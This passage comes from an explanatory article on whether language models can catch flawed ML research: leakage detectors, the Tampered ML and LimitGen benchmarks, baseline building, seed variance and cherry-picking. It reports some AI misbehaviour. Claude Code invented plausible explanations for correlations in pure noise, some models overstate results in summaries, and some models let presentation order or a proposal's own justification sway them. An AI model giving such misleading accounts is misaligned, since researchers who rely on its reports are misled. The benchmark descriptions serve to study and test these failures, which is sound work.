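X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_best, y)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
print(model.score(X_test, y_test))
```

The detector identifies `X_train` as training data from the model's `fit` call and `X_test` as test data from its `score` call. It traces both back to `X_best`, and then to a step that combines information from every row of `X` and `y`. The training data therefore depend on the test rows, so the detector reports preprocessing leakage. It reports overlap leakage if the same rows reach both calls, and multi-test leakage if the notebook evaluates models on validation data but never on a separate test set.

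According to a summary in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025), the detector was 92.9% accurate and found leakage in about 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms. The paper also describes a detector by Drobnjakovic, Subotić and Urban that found 30 real leaks in 2,088 notebooks with a precision of 94%, which means about two false alarms. It found leaks in at most 1.4% of notebooks, about a twentieth of the first detector's rate. The two teams used different notebooks and different rules. The rule for multi-test leakage may explain much of the gap, because it flags notebooks that have no separate test set, even when the analyst keeps one in another file.

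Static analysis examines only the code, so it can't detect leaks that depend on what the data contains or how the experiment was run. In the X-ray experiment from the first section, the code splits the images before doing anything else and uses every variable correctly. The leak exists only because some images show the same patient. Static analysis also can't detect that a column called `rx_code` records a prescription written after the diagnosis, or that someone ran the notebook forty times and kept the best result.

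Static analysis takes little compute and gives the same result every time for the leaks it covers. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) puts the three checks into a widely used code editor and can rewrite the notebook to remove a leak. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes that machine learning libraries reject a leaking call when the program runs. Such runtime checks may suit code written by agents particularly well, since they don't depend on anyone reading the code.

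### Language models as leakage detectors

Alturayeif and Hassine tested whether language models could replace hand-written rules. They labelled 1,904 code snippets from Kaggle, of which 115 had a leak, and kept 381 for testing. They gave an OpenAI GPT model a definition of leakage and asked whether each snippet had any, with no examples or with up to five of each kind. They also trained CodeBERT, a much smaller model for code, on the labelled snippets. In one version, called active learning, people next labelled the snippets for which CodeBERT's predictions were least certain, which reduced the number of labels needed from 1,523 to 698.

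The false positive rates here are calculated from the recall, the precision and the size of the test set. Judging by the reported recalls, about 25 snippets in the test set had leaks.

| | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no examples | 38% | 6% | about 40% |
| GPT, three examples of each kind | 52% | 19% | about 15% |
| GPT, five examples of each kind | 66% | 10% | about 40% |
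| CodeBERT, all labels | 64% | 83% | about 1% |
| CodeBERT, active learning | 70% | 86% | about 1% |

Without examples, GPT flagged leak-free snippets about as often as leaking ones. Its precision was 6%, about what random flagging would achieve, since 25 of the 381 snippets leaked. Increasing the number of examples from three to five raised recall but more than doubled the false alarms.

These results are a poor guide to current models. The article's reference for GPT dates from 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since. The snippets were also isolated blocks of code, which often didn't show whether the data was split before or after the step in question. An agent with the whole repository could check the order.

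CodeBERT's advantage may also be partly an artefact. People copy code freely on Kaggle, and Alturayeif and Hassine split the snippets at random, so the training set may contain near-copies of some test snippets. Those copies would help a model trained on the snippets but do little for one that only reads a prompt. Alturayeif and Hassine say the test set did not influence decisions about the model. However, their active learning stops when a score no longer improves, and they describe no validation set and don't make clear which data produced that score. They also did not run a static detector on the same snippets, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with one.

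#### Finding leakage from the paper alone

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several recent language models only a published paper on recognising hand gestures from rescue drones. The models independently identified data leakage, using the evaluation procedure, the learning curves and the reported scores. The study concludes that a publication can contain enough evidence for a model to find some leaks.

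That is encouraging, but the test used only one paper, which had a known flaw. A model that reports leakage whenever accuracy is close to 100% would have passed, because the test included no sound papers. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share this tendency. A fairer test would pair each flawed experiment with a sound version, as *Tampered ML* (2026) does for leakage and other flaws.

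Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, concluded that reading the papers could not have revealed any of the errors in the civil war studies. Both findings can be true, because researchers may report splitting gesture images at random, which reveals the leak, but they rarely report which rows they used to fill in missing values. However good the model, its recall from papers alone is therefore limited by how much detail the papers include.

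### Checks that need the data

A program can easily find exact duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each item and looking for matches between the training and test sets. To find near-duplicates, such as a cropped copy of an image, it turns each item into a list of numbers that captures its content, then finds the closest training item for every test item. With 8,000 training images and 1,000 test images, that is eight million comparisons, which a computer can do very quickly.

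It is hard to decide how similar two records must be to count as a leak. Chest X-rays of two healthy people can look more alike than two X-rays of one patient taken years apart, so a strict threshold misses leaks and a loose one raises false alarms. Patient identifiers, when they exist, show which records belong to the same patient. *bioLeak* (2026) describes a software package that keeps all of a patient's records on one side of the split and refits every preprocessing step on the training part. For data collected over time, it can also leave a gap between the training and test periods. Without a gap, if the label is "readmitted within 30 days", the label of a patient discharged a week before the test period depends partly on what happens during that period.

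After finding duplicates, a checker can estimate the harm. If a share $d$ of test items have a copy in the training set and the model gets all of those right, while its accuracy on new items is $a$, the reported accuracy is

$$d + (1-d)\,a = a + d\,(1-a).$$

With 10% duplicates and a true accuracy of 80%, the reported accuracy is 82%. Removing the duplicates and rescoring the model gives the true accuracy without retraining.

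If an agent can run the code, another good test for leaks in feature selection is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure from the start. A sound procedure should then do no better than chance, whereas the one in the demonstration would still report an error near 3%. Shuffling does not expose a feature that stands in for the label, because it breaks the link between the two. To find such a feature, the agent can train a model on each feature alone and investigate any that predicts the label almost perfectly. Some legitimate features also do this, so a person who knows the subject may have to decide whether the feature is a leak.

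#### Test items that a pretrained model has already seen

When an experiment uses a pretrained language model, the test items may have leaked into the model's training data before the experiment began. The most direct check is to search that data for the test items. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched the training data of the StarCoder family of models for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. Developers of many other models disclose only part of their training data, so outsiders can't run the same search.

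Researchers who cannot see a model's training data have to infer contamination from how the model behaves. *SrDetection* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a piece of code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, and compares the model's response to the original and the rewrites. The original should be unusually predictable to a model that has memorised it. But rewritten code may also be less natural, which would make the original more predictable even to a model that had never seen it. Testing such a method therefore requires models whose training data are known, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as correct detections.

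## Can models recognise an experiment that cannot support its claim?

The best language models can usually identify a flawed experimental design when they see it next to a sound one. They are much less reliable when they judge a single design. The code can be correct and the test set free of leaked data, but a flawed design still can't support the claim because the researchers compared or measured the wrong things.

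### Confounds, weak baselines, missing ablations and wrong metrics

The X-ray comparison was confounded because the two networks differed in more than the new layer. A weak baseline, such as an outdated method or a good method with poor settings, causes a similar problem because beating it proves little.

A paper can include an ablation table and still lack the ablation that matters. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI agents, contains a draft table with these accuracies:

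| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.2 |
| Baseline + A | 66.2 |
| Baseline + A + B | 67.2 |
| Baseline + A + B + C | 67.7 |

The draft's intended conclusion is that module A provides the largest gain, but no row has B without A. If A and B correct mostly the same mistakes, whichever is added first gets the credit for fixing them, and B alone might also reach 66.

A metric can also fail to measure what the claim is about. Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together, and papers in the field often report normalized mutual information, which compares the groups a network forms with the true classes. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim computed this score for untrained networks with random parameters in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). The networks scored 14 to 24 out of 100 on datasets with about 200 classes, but 73 to 81 on one with about 20,000. A score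 of 80 on that dataset is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything.

### A hundred tuning trials against five

Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good. Each tuning trial uses random settings, and accuracy across settings follows a bell curve with a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of one point. The team runs 100 trials for its own method and 5 for the baseline, and keeps the best of each. On average, the best of 5 trials is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it.

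| | Trials | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100 | 90.5% |
| Baseline | 5 | 89.2% |
| Baseline with equal tuning | 100 | 90.5% |

With unequal tuning, the new method leads by 1.3 points on average. It wins 95% of the time because each of the 105 trials is equally likely to be the best, and 100 of them belong to the new method. Equal tuning removes the lead. If the new method were a full point worse at every setting, unequal tuning would still give it a lead of about 0.3 points on average.

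To spot this flaw, a reviewer has to know how many tuning trials each method received. Repeating the runs with more seeds would not expose it, because the new method's settings are better than the baseline's and a significance test would tend to confirm the gap.

### Three fields in which such flaws reached print

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) ran the equal-tuning comparison on real systems. Language models at the time often used an LSTM, a network design from 1997 that reads text one word at a time. Papers had reported better scores for newer designs, including the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same parameter budget and used the same automatic tuner on them, which needed thousands of evaluations to converge.

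They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. These are the results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text:

| Design | Earlier published result (24 to 28 million parameters) | Equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

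The ranking changed, and the old design, the LSTM, came first. Melis and colleagues retrained with different seeds and estimated that a gap of 1.0 was statistically robust, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS is probably real. The LSTM also did best on a second dataset, and the three designs were nearly level on a third. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's developers had tuned their own method more than the baseline, which is hard to avoid because people develop a method by trying out settings.

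Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce 7 with reasonable effort. They kept the published settings for these seven and compared them with simple baselines, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, tuning each baseline over 35 trials. Six of the seven did not consistently beat the baselines. The seventh did, but it did not beat a well-tuned linear model.

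On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural method whose paper had left out that baseline. Most of the papers described baseline tuning in too little detail for a reader to judge whether the comparison was fair. Later papers also used some of the beaten neural methods as baselines, which made their own comparisons weak too. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

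Confounds undermined many comparisons in metric learning. Musgrave and colleagues describe a widely cited 2017 paper that claimed huge gains using a network called ResNet50, while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 43.5% on a dataset of car photographs and GoogleNet scored 33.9%. A 2019 paper did not mention that its code froze some of the network's parameters, which added two points on a dataset of birds. Many papers also copied low scores for the classic methods from earlier papers, where poor implementations seem to have caused them.

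Musgrave and colleagues then compared 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, giving each the same network, 50 rounds of tuning without the test set, and ten final runs. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In this comparison, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy on bird images, at 68.1%, and trailed the best newer method by 3.7 points on car images and 3.1 on product images.

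These studies show that peer reviewers can miss the same kind of flaw in paper after paper for years. But they can't establish how common such flaws are, because people tend to reanalyse fields they already suspect.

### How Tampered ML plants a flaw in a proposal

*Tampered ML*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether language models notice flaws like these before anyone runs the experiment. It has 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one proposal describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is nearly identical with a planted flaw.

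The experiments come from 981 papers that three leading machine learning conferences selected as highlights between 2024 and 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, builds each pair in four steps:

1. It lists the facts of one experiment, including the data, tuning, metrics and controls, and marks whatever the paper leaves out as unspecified.
2. It turns the list into a proposal, typically of about 1,050 words.
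3. It plans one flaw that would undermine the experiment's conclusion.
4. It edits the flaw into a copy of the proposal, typically changing 2% of the text, or about 20 words.

In the X-ray experiment, the original proposal might give both networks 40 tuning trials. The edited version might leave the baseline on its published settings "for comparability with earlier work". The comparison would then be unfair because only the other network is tuned, even though the stated reason sounds careful.

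Further language model calls check the pair. The original must match the paper and make sense by itself. The edit must change the experiment that someone would run, and it must not match another variant in the paper. A reader must be able to detect the flaw without the paper, and the wording must not reveal which proposal was edited. If a pair fails a check, the pipeline tries to repair it once and discards it if that fails.

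The researchers sorted the flaws into eight categories, including these six:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Another factor changes along with the one under study |
| Unfair comparison | One method gets more tuning, more information or a more favourable scoring rule |
| Measurement mismatch | The metric, baseline or reference point does not fit the claim |
| Blocked mechanism | The setup removes the situation in which the method would help, such as testing a remedy for wrong labels on clean data |
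| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The experiment relies on a theorem but violates its conditions |
| Data leakage | The method uses information that should be unavailable |

The other two are circular evaluations, such as letting one model both choose and grade the answers, and degenerate comparisons, such as comparing two conditions that cannot produce different results. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs and data leakage only 2.8%.

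### Results in both presentation orders

The model under test receives the research question and both proposals and chooses the more methodologically sound one. It then chooses again with the proposals in the opposite order and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first proposal would score zero.

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of them, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%.

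Some models' choices depended heavily on which design came first. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of presentations, but it picked the original in both orders for only 43% of pairs. On almost half of the pairs, it picked the original in one order and the flawed design in the other. When a model was right in only one order, the original usually came first in that order. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

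The researchers had another language model read the reasoning behind each correct choice. It judged that 92% of Opus 4.6's correct choices came with a correct explanation of the planted flaw, so lucky guesses don't account for these half-right answers. Opus 4.6 could find the flaw but did not reliably count it against the design. In one pair, the edited proposal left failed cases out of a win rate. A model called this a red flag when the proposals were shown in one order and praised it when they were swapped.

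When models chose the flawed design, they often gave reasons that sound like good reviewing:

- They treated detail and openness as rigour. One model noticed that the edited design leaked some information about the right answers, but preferred it because the leak was disclosed and the other design left the procedure unspecified.
- They treated common practice as proof of validity. One model favoured a flawed design because it followed the usual approach in its field.
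- They repeated the edited proposal's own justification as if it were evidence.

These habits would be a serious weakness in a reviewer of AI-written proposals, since language models are good at writing specific, conventional and well-justified text. The flaws in metric learning survived in a similar way, because later papers followed common practice and copied the low baseline scores.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a planted flaw, and better still when told the flaw's category. A checklist of common flaws might therefore help a model reviewer, but nobody can tell the model in advance which category applies to a real proposal.

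### What a score of 77.9% means

Some of the errors belong to the benchmark. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair, and judged whether each flaw was real and consequential. After adjusting for the large share of difficult pairs in this sample, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with an uncertainty range of 81% to 91%. In many of the rejected pairs, the reviewer considered the edited design a legitimate alternative. If Opus 5 did no better than guessing on the other 14%, its accuracy on the valid pairs would be

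$$\frac{0.779 - 0.14 \times 0.25}{0.86} \approx 0.87.$$

The 86% may be too high, because the reviewers gave their verdict after seeing the intended answer and an explanation of the flaw. Before seeing these, they chose the original design in 59% of the 210 pairs and the edited design in 73 pairs, 46 of which they later called valid. The 59% can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, because the sample favoured pairs that strong models had failed and reviewers could also answer "unclear".

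The researchers removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. This makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of planted flaws, so Opus 5 would probably spot a typical one more often than its 77.9% score suggests. However, a language model thought of these flaws, and other language models could recognise them. The benchmark is missing flaws that no model would think of, which may be common in real research.

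Comparing two proposals is also easier than criticising one, because the model can focus on the words that differ. The researchers therefore took 1,000 of the pairs and had models rate each proposal alone, three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original a higher average rating than the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. All the models scored lower than when they saw both proposals, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

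Even this is easier than real reviewing, because a reviewer has to decide whether to flag a proposal without seeing its twin's rating. A sound proposal on a difficult subject may get a lower rating than a flawed one on an easy subject. *Tampered ML* does not provide recall or a false positive rate at any rating cutoff.

Anthropic makes both of the leading models, employs two of the four researchers and has a third in its fellowship programme. I see no sign that this distorted the results, which are unflattering to several Claude models. But Claude models wrote and checked the pairs, which could favour or handicap the Claude models being tested. Outsiders can examine a public subset of the pairs and request the rest, but they can't recreate the full set because the researchers have not released the pipeline that built it. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, so it does not establish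 which company's models are best at this.

### Do models notice what is missing?

To notice a missing baseline, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain, because there is no suspicious sentence to find. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced LimitGen, a benchmark that tests this by deleting or changing parts of papers. Starting with 500 papers on language processing, people chose suitable edits, GPT-4o made them, and people checked the results. This produced 1,000 test items covering 11 kinds of limitation, including 62 papers without proper baselines and 62 without an ablation.

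The model reads the altered paper and names up to three limitations. The instructions specify which aspect of the paper to criticise, such as the experimental design, so the model's criticism is not entirely unprompted. An answer counts as correct if one of the limitations is of the right kind.

| | Right kind of limitation | Quality of the criticism (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (on a sample) | 86.0% | 3.52 |
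| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o with related papers | 64.2% | 1.71 |
| MARG, a group of cooperating agents | 68.1% | 1.83 |

Related papers presumably help because they show which baselines and datasets are normal in a field. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

The percentages are also easy to inflate. The experimental design category has only four kinds of limitation: too few baselines, too few datasets, unsuitable datasets and no ablation. A program that made the same three complaints about every paper would be correct about 75% of the time. The other categories have two or three kinds each, so a fixed list of complaints could score about 94% overall, higher than the human experts, without the program reading the papers. The quality score is more informative because it rewards criticism specific to the paper. The gap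 between GPT-4o and people is much larger on that score.

The deletions can also leave traces. One altered paper has no competing methods left, but its text still includes a claimed improvement of 1.99%, with no indication of what it is relative to. The flaws in the papers from the three reanalyses were harder to spot because those papers had baselines, though badly tuned ones.

More recent work suggests that models often complain about baselines. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses in human and machine reviews into 14 themes and found that weak comparison with baselines was particularly common in the machine reviews. Insufficient ablations were another recurring theme. But these complaints would suit almost any paper, so their frequency doesn't show that they are accurate. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher,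 2026) notes that models without special preparation often produce superficial or general limitations.

*PRISM* (2026) scored automated reviewers on identifying critical flaws in conference papers. For ICLR 2026, a system called Reviewer2 scored 0.59, human reviewers 0.33, and another system, SEA, 0.17. The two systems' scores differ too much for "AI reviewers" to be a useful category. A high score for finding flaws should also be reported with a count of false complaints.

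*Act As a Real Researcher* includes a task that is harder to pass with stock complaints. An agent gets the logs of 150 experiments and has to work out which ablations are missing, then judge whether they were left out because their results were unfavourable. According to the paper, agents often accept the reported results at face value.

### Building the missing baseline

An agent that can run code doesn't have to argue about whether a baseline is too weak. It can build a better one. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had Claude Opus 5 do this for 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, all of which had proposed a deep learning method. In each attempt, the agent wrote one script that could run for 30 minutes without a GPU or any pretrained model. Ellington and colleagues measured how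 much of the published method's advantage the script recovered:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{new baseline} - \text{trivial predictor}}{\text{published method} - \text{trivial predictor}}.$$

A trivial predictor might always answer with the most common class. If it scores 50%, the published method 90% and the new baseline 88%, the strength is 0.95.

The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the agent's typical attempt matched or beat the published method. This is good evidence that an agent can supply a useful comparison with little effort. Those 12 studies were not necessarily wrong, since a study may make other claims, and Ellington and colleagues could not always reconstruct the original task exactly. Some of the baselines were not very simple, as 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch. The documentation for most tasks also stated the published score,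 which gave the agent a target.

On nine tasks, removing the paper's text lowered the agent's median strength only from 0.88 to about 0.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agent can therefore build a strong baseline without noticing that the paper lacks one. But this works only if the data are available and the claim is about a prediction score. Building a baseline can't establish whether a metric fits the claim, because that depends on what the researchers meant to show.

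## Can models catch conclusions that the statistics do not support?

Language models seem to catch most of the statistical flaws that researchers plant, but they also wrongly flag many sound analyses. It is less clear how well they detect overstated claims, and several models overstate results themselves when they summarise a paper.

An experiment with correct code and a strong baseline can still lead to a false conclusion. The gain may be no larger than the random variation between runs, the team may have reported only its best results, or the claim may cover more than the team tested.

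### How far a score moves by chance

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much a network's score changes across repeated training runs. They used five tasks, including classifying photographs and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they did 200 runs that varied only that source.

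Redrawing the data changed the score the most. Changing the starting parameters usually produced less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation), about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated an automatic search for good settings 20 times, and the differences between the chosen settings added about as much variance as the starting parameters did. Overall, chance variation was about as large as the improvements published papers had claimed on such tasks.

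Bouthillier and colleagues cite studies, including Henderson and colleagues (2018), showing that careless choices of settings make results hard to reproduce and comparisons unfair. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, changing only the seed can alter the result a great deal. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) credits this finding to Agarwal and colleagues (2021), among others.

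Two calculations show how much this matters. Suppose that a new method and its baseline are equally good, and that the accuracy of each has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds. The best of five runs, like the best of five tuning trials in the previous section, is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. A team that reports it therefore gains

$$1.163 \times 0.5 \approx 0.58 \text{ points}$$

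over the baseline's average without any real improvement.

Now suppose that the team reports honest averages of five seeds for each method, and the new one is 0.6 points ahead. The standard error of the difference, which is its expected chance variation, is $0.5\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5}$, or 0.32 points. The gain in standard errors is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.5\sqrt{2/5}} \approx 1.9.$$

The usual threshold is about 2.0 if the spread between seeds is known, and 2.3 if the team has to estimate it from these ten runs. The result falls short either way, but it doesn't show the method is useless. With an estimated spread of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.6, the team would need about 12 runs of each method.

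The two gains are almost the same size, so a reader who sees "+0.6" can't tell which one it is unless the paper says whether the number is a maximum or an average.

Adding seeds does not make up for a small test set. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, its accuracy on a random set of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or 0.95 points. Some of this variation cancels out when two networks are compared on the same images, because images that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

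Bouthillier and colleagues recommend three remedies:

- Vary as many sources of randomness as possible from run to run, including the data split and the tuning. If every run uses the same split, averaging the runs can't remove the luck of that split.
- Ask how often the new method would beat the old one in a single run, and claim an improvement only if that probability is high enough. With a true gain of 0.6 points and the spread above, it is about 80%.
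- Test on many random splits instead of one fixed test set, which makes small improvements easier to detect.

Repeating the tuning for every run takes a great deal of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and varying everything else came reasonably close to the ideal estimate with about a fiftieth of the compute.

### Gains in mathematical reasoning that did not hold up

Hochlehnert and colleagues examined papers that claimed to make small language models better at solving mathematics problems. Many of these papers used AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score.

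In the reanalysis, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. If the answers to the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure may instead be the gap between unusually good and bad runs. Even so, a single run can't reliably show a gain of a few points.

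Other details of the evaluation also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. The original papers had used different temperatures, different limits on answer length, and anywhere from 1 to 64 attempts per problem.

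When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all models with one standard procedure, many scores fell well below the published ones. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the improvements from recent methods were all within the range of scores that the starting model reached with different seeds. That alone does not rule out a real improvement, because an average over many runs can be higher and still lie within the range of single runs. But they also found few statistically significant gains from reinforcement learning when the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's answers. Training on worked examples produced steadier gains.

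They recommend at least ten runs on small test sets. Even with ten runs per method, if the standard deviation is 6 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.7 points, so only a gain of more than about 5.6 points would be significant. A model reviewing the paper could easily do this calculation if the paper reported the standard deviation and the number of runs.

### Selective reporting and multiple comparisons

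A team can also mislead readers by cherry-picking, which means choosing what to report after seeing the results. Suppose a method makes no real difference, and its score is equally likely to rise or fall slightly on each of ten datasets. There is about a 95% chance that at least three datasets will show a gain, and the team can report only those. It can also cherry-pick metrics or checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). If scores at 20 checkpoints varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would be about 0.9 points above the average. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar scores, so the gap is usually smaller.

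Multiple comparisons can produce a false finding even when no one intends to mislead. At the conventional 5% level, 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25%.

Kucharski reports in *The era of the statisticAIn?* that the coding agent Claude Code searched a dataset of pure noise for correlations, found some, and gave a plausible explanation for each. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, so nine or ten would pass the 5% threshold by chance. This is one anecdote, but it shows why a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a correlation is real.

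A checker that can rerun the analysis can count false findings directly. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does this for searches for the kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. The researchers shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern the search found was false. The search compares candidate patterns with meaningless decoys. On one benchmark, it reported at least one false pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles with 100 decoys and in 9.8% with 1,000 decoys. Requiring the pattern to appear again in data set aside for confirmation reduced the 9.8% to 3.7%.

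Most of these practices leave little trace in the finished paper:

| Problem | What a checker must see |
|---|---|
| Best seed reported as typical | The scores of all runs, or a clear statement of what the number is |
| Chosen datasets | Every dataset the team tried, or a plan written beforehand |
| Chosen metric | Every metric the program computed |
| Chosen checkpoint | The rule for choosing it and the data the rule used |
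| Multiple comparisons | The number of tests, including unreported ones |
| A claim wider than the tests | The claim and the list of settings tested |

Only the last problem is usually visible from the paper alone. A reviewer may suspect cherry-picking if a paper omits a dataset that competing papers all use, but the omission may have an innocent reason. The evidence on selective reporting by AI systems that run whole studies therefore depends heavily on logs, which a later section covers.

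### Planted flaws and false alarms

Chelate and Heuer (2026) tested language models on purpose-built statistical workflows, some with planted flaws. Dong (2026) reports in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* that the models almost always detected the flaws but also flagged 17 to 50% of the correct scripts.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 scripts are flawed and a model catches all of them. At the lower false positive rate, it also flags 136 sound scripts, for a precision of 60%. At the higher rate, it flags 400 sound scripts, so precision drops to 33% and a researcher would investigate two false alarms for every real flaw.

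The result needs confirmation. The paper appeared on clawRxiv, where AI agents publish papers on their own, so its authors may not be people. But similar trade-offs appeared in other tests.

Dong had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read programs that solve steps of scientific problems, including 81 that failed tests written by scientists and 150 that passed. The model read the same programs in two versions of the task, one with instructions that opened with the whole problem and another with instructions that named the single step the program was supposed to solve. When the model read a program several times, the program counted as flagged if the model raised a serious objection in any of the readings.

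| | Failing programs flagged | Passing programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Single step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Single step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |

In the first version, the model sometimes objected that a program did not solve the whole problem, although nobody had asked for that. The false positive rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. Seven additional readings raised recall by 11 points but also raised the false positive rate by 16 points.

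Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. In another of Dong's studies, the model checked short reports of numerical results against the program and its log. It flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports. A language model, not a person, judged that eight of the 12 objections identified real defects, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. If those judgments are right, only four objections were mistaken, and the false positive rate drops from 16% to about 5%.

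*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a similar result for scientific code. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached its review, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect. Another model rejected none of the 69. Most of the objections to those 69 changes were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests. The 17 to 50% of correct scripts that Chelate and Heuer's models flagged may also include some with real weaknesses, but the number of flags doesn't show how many.

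#### Where a program does better

Ordinary code can do some of this checking. In Dong's study of reported results, a program compared every number in the report with its source. It caught all 49 planted inconsistencies and flagged no clean reports. But the program caught none of the 25 wrong results that Dong wrote consistently into the log, the results file and the report. The model flagged 23 of those, usually by working out the answer from the code. Two of the 23 objections relied on wrong calculations. The reports were also small enough for the model to do the arithmetic by hand.

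*From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a program with language models on research claims, some of which had planted faults. All received the same evidence. The program gave the correct verdict in all 504 cases. A language model did so in 458, and a language model with a calculator in 385, partly because the model with the calculator failed to finish some cases. No method raised a false alarm on the 19 valid claims, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be as high as about 15%.

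This suggests splitting the work of checking a claim such as "our method gains 0.6 points on average" between a language model and a program. The model can find the numbers and translate the claim into a condition, and the program can compute the difference and its standard error. The model still has to detect when a test is missing or wrong for the claim.

Models may know enough statistical theory to catch unsupported conclusions. *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* asked six model configurations about common false statements. They endorsed far fewer when given the statements one at a time instead of all together, and some made no errors. But the list had no true statements, so the test could not show whether models would also reject true ones. The explanations were also less reliable than the verdicts. Models often rejected a statement correctly but made another mistake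 in explaining why, such as applying a significance threshold mechanically. A model that does this might dismiss the gain of 1.9 standard errors as "no effect", which the statistics do not support either.

### Overstated claims in abstracts and summaries

A team can report all its numbers correctly and still claim too much. Suppose a method gains 4 points on one dataset and loses 0.2 or 0.3 on each of four others, for an average gain of 0.6. "Best on average" is accurate, but "better than previous methods" suggests a general advantage that the results do not show. *Position* (2026), a paper on state-of-the-art claims, argues that readers often take average rankings as a sign of broad superiority even when the evidence is narrow or mixed.

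To recognise an overstatement, a checker has to separate a paper's results from the authors' claims about them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) gives a model judge an evidence sheet that lists every result reported in the body of a paper, along with the test conditions. The judge then decides whether each claim is supported, overstated, contradicted, a matter of interpretation or not covered. The judge may not count the authors' own opinions as evidence, even when the sheet repeats them. This precaution is useful because models in *Tampered ML* often accepted a flawed proposal's own justification.

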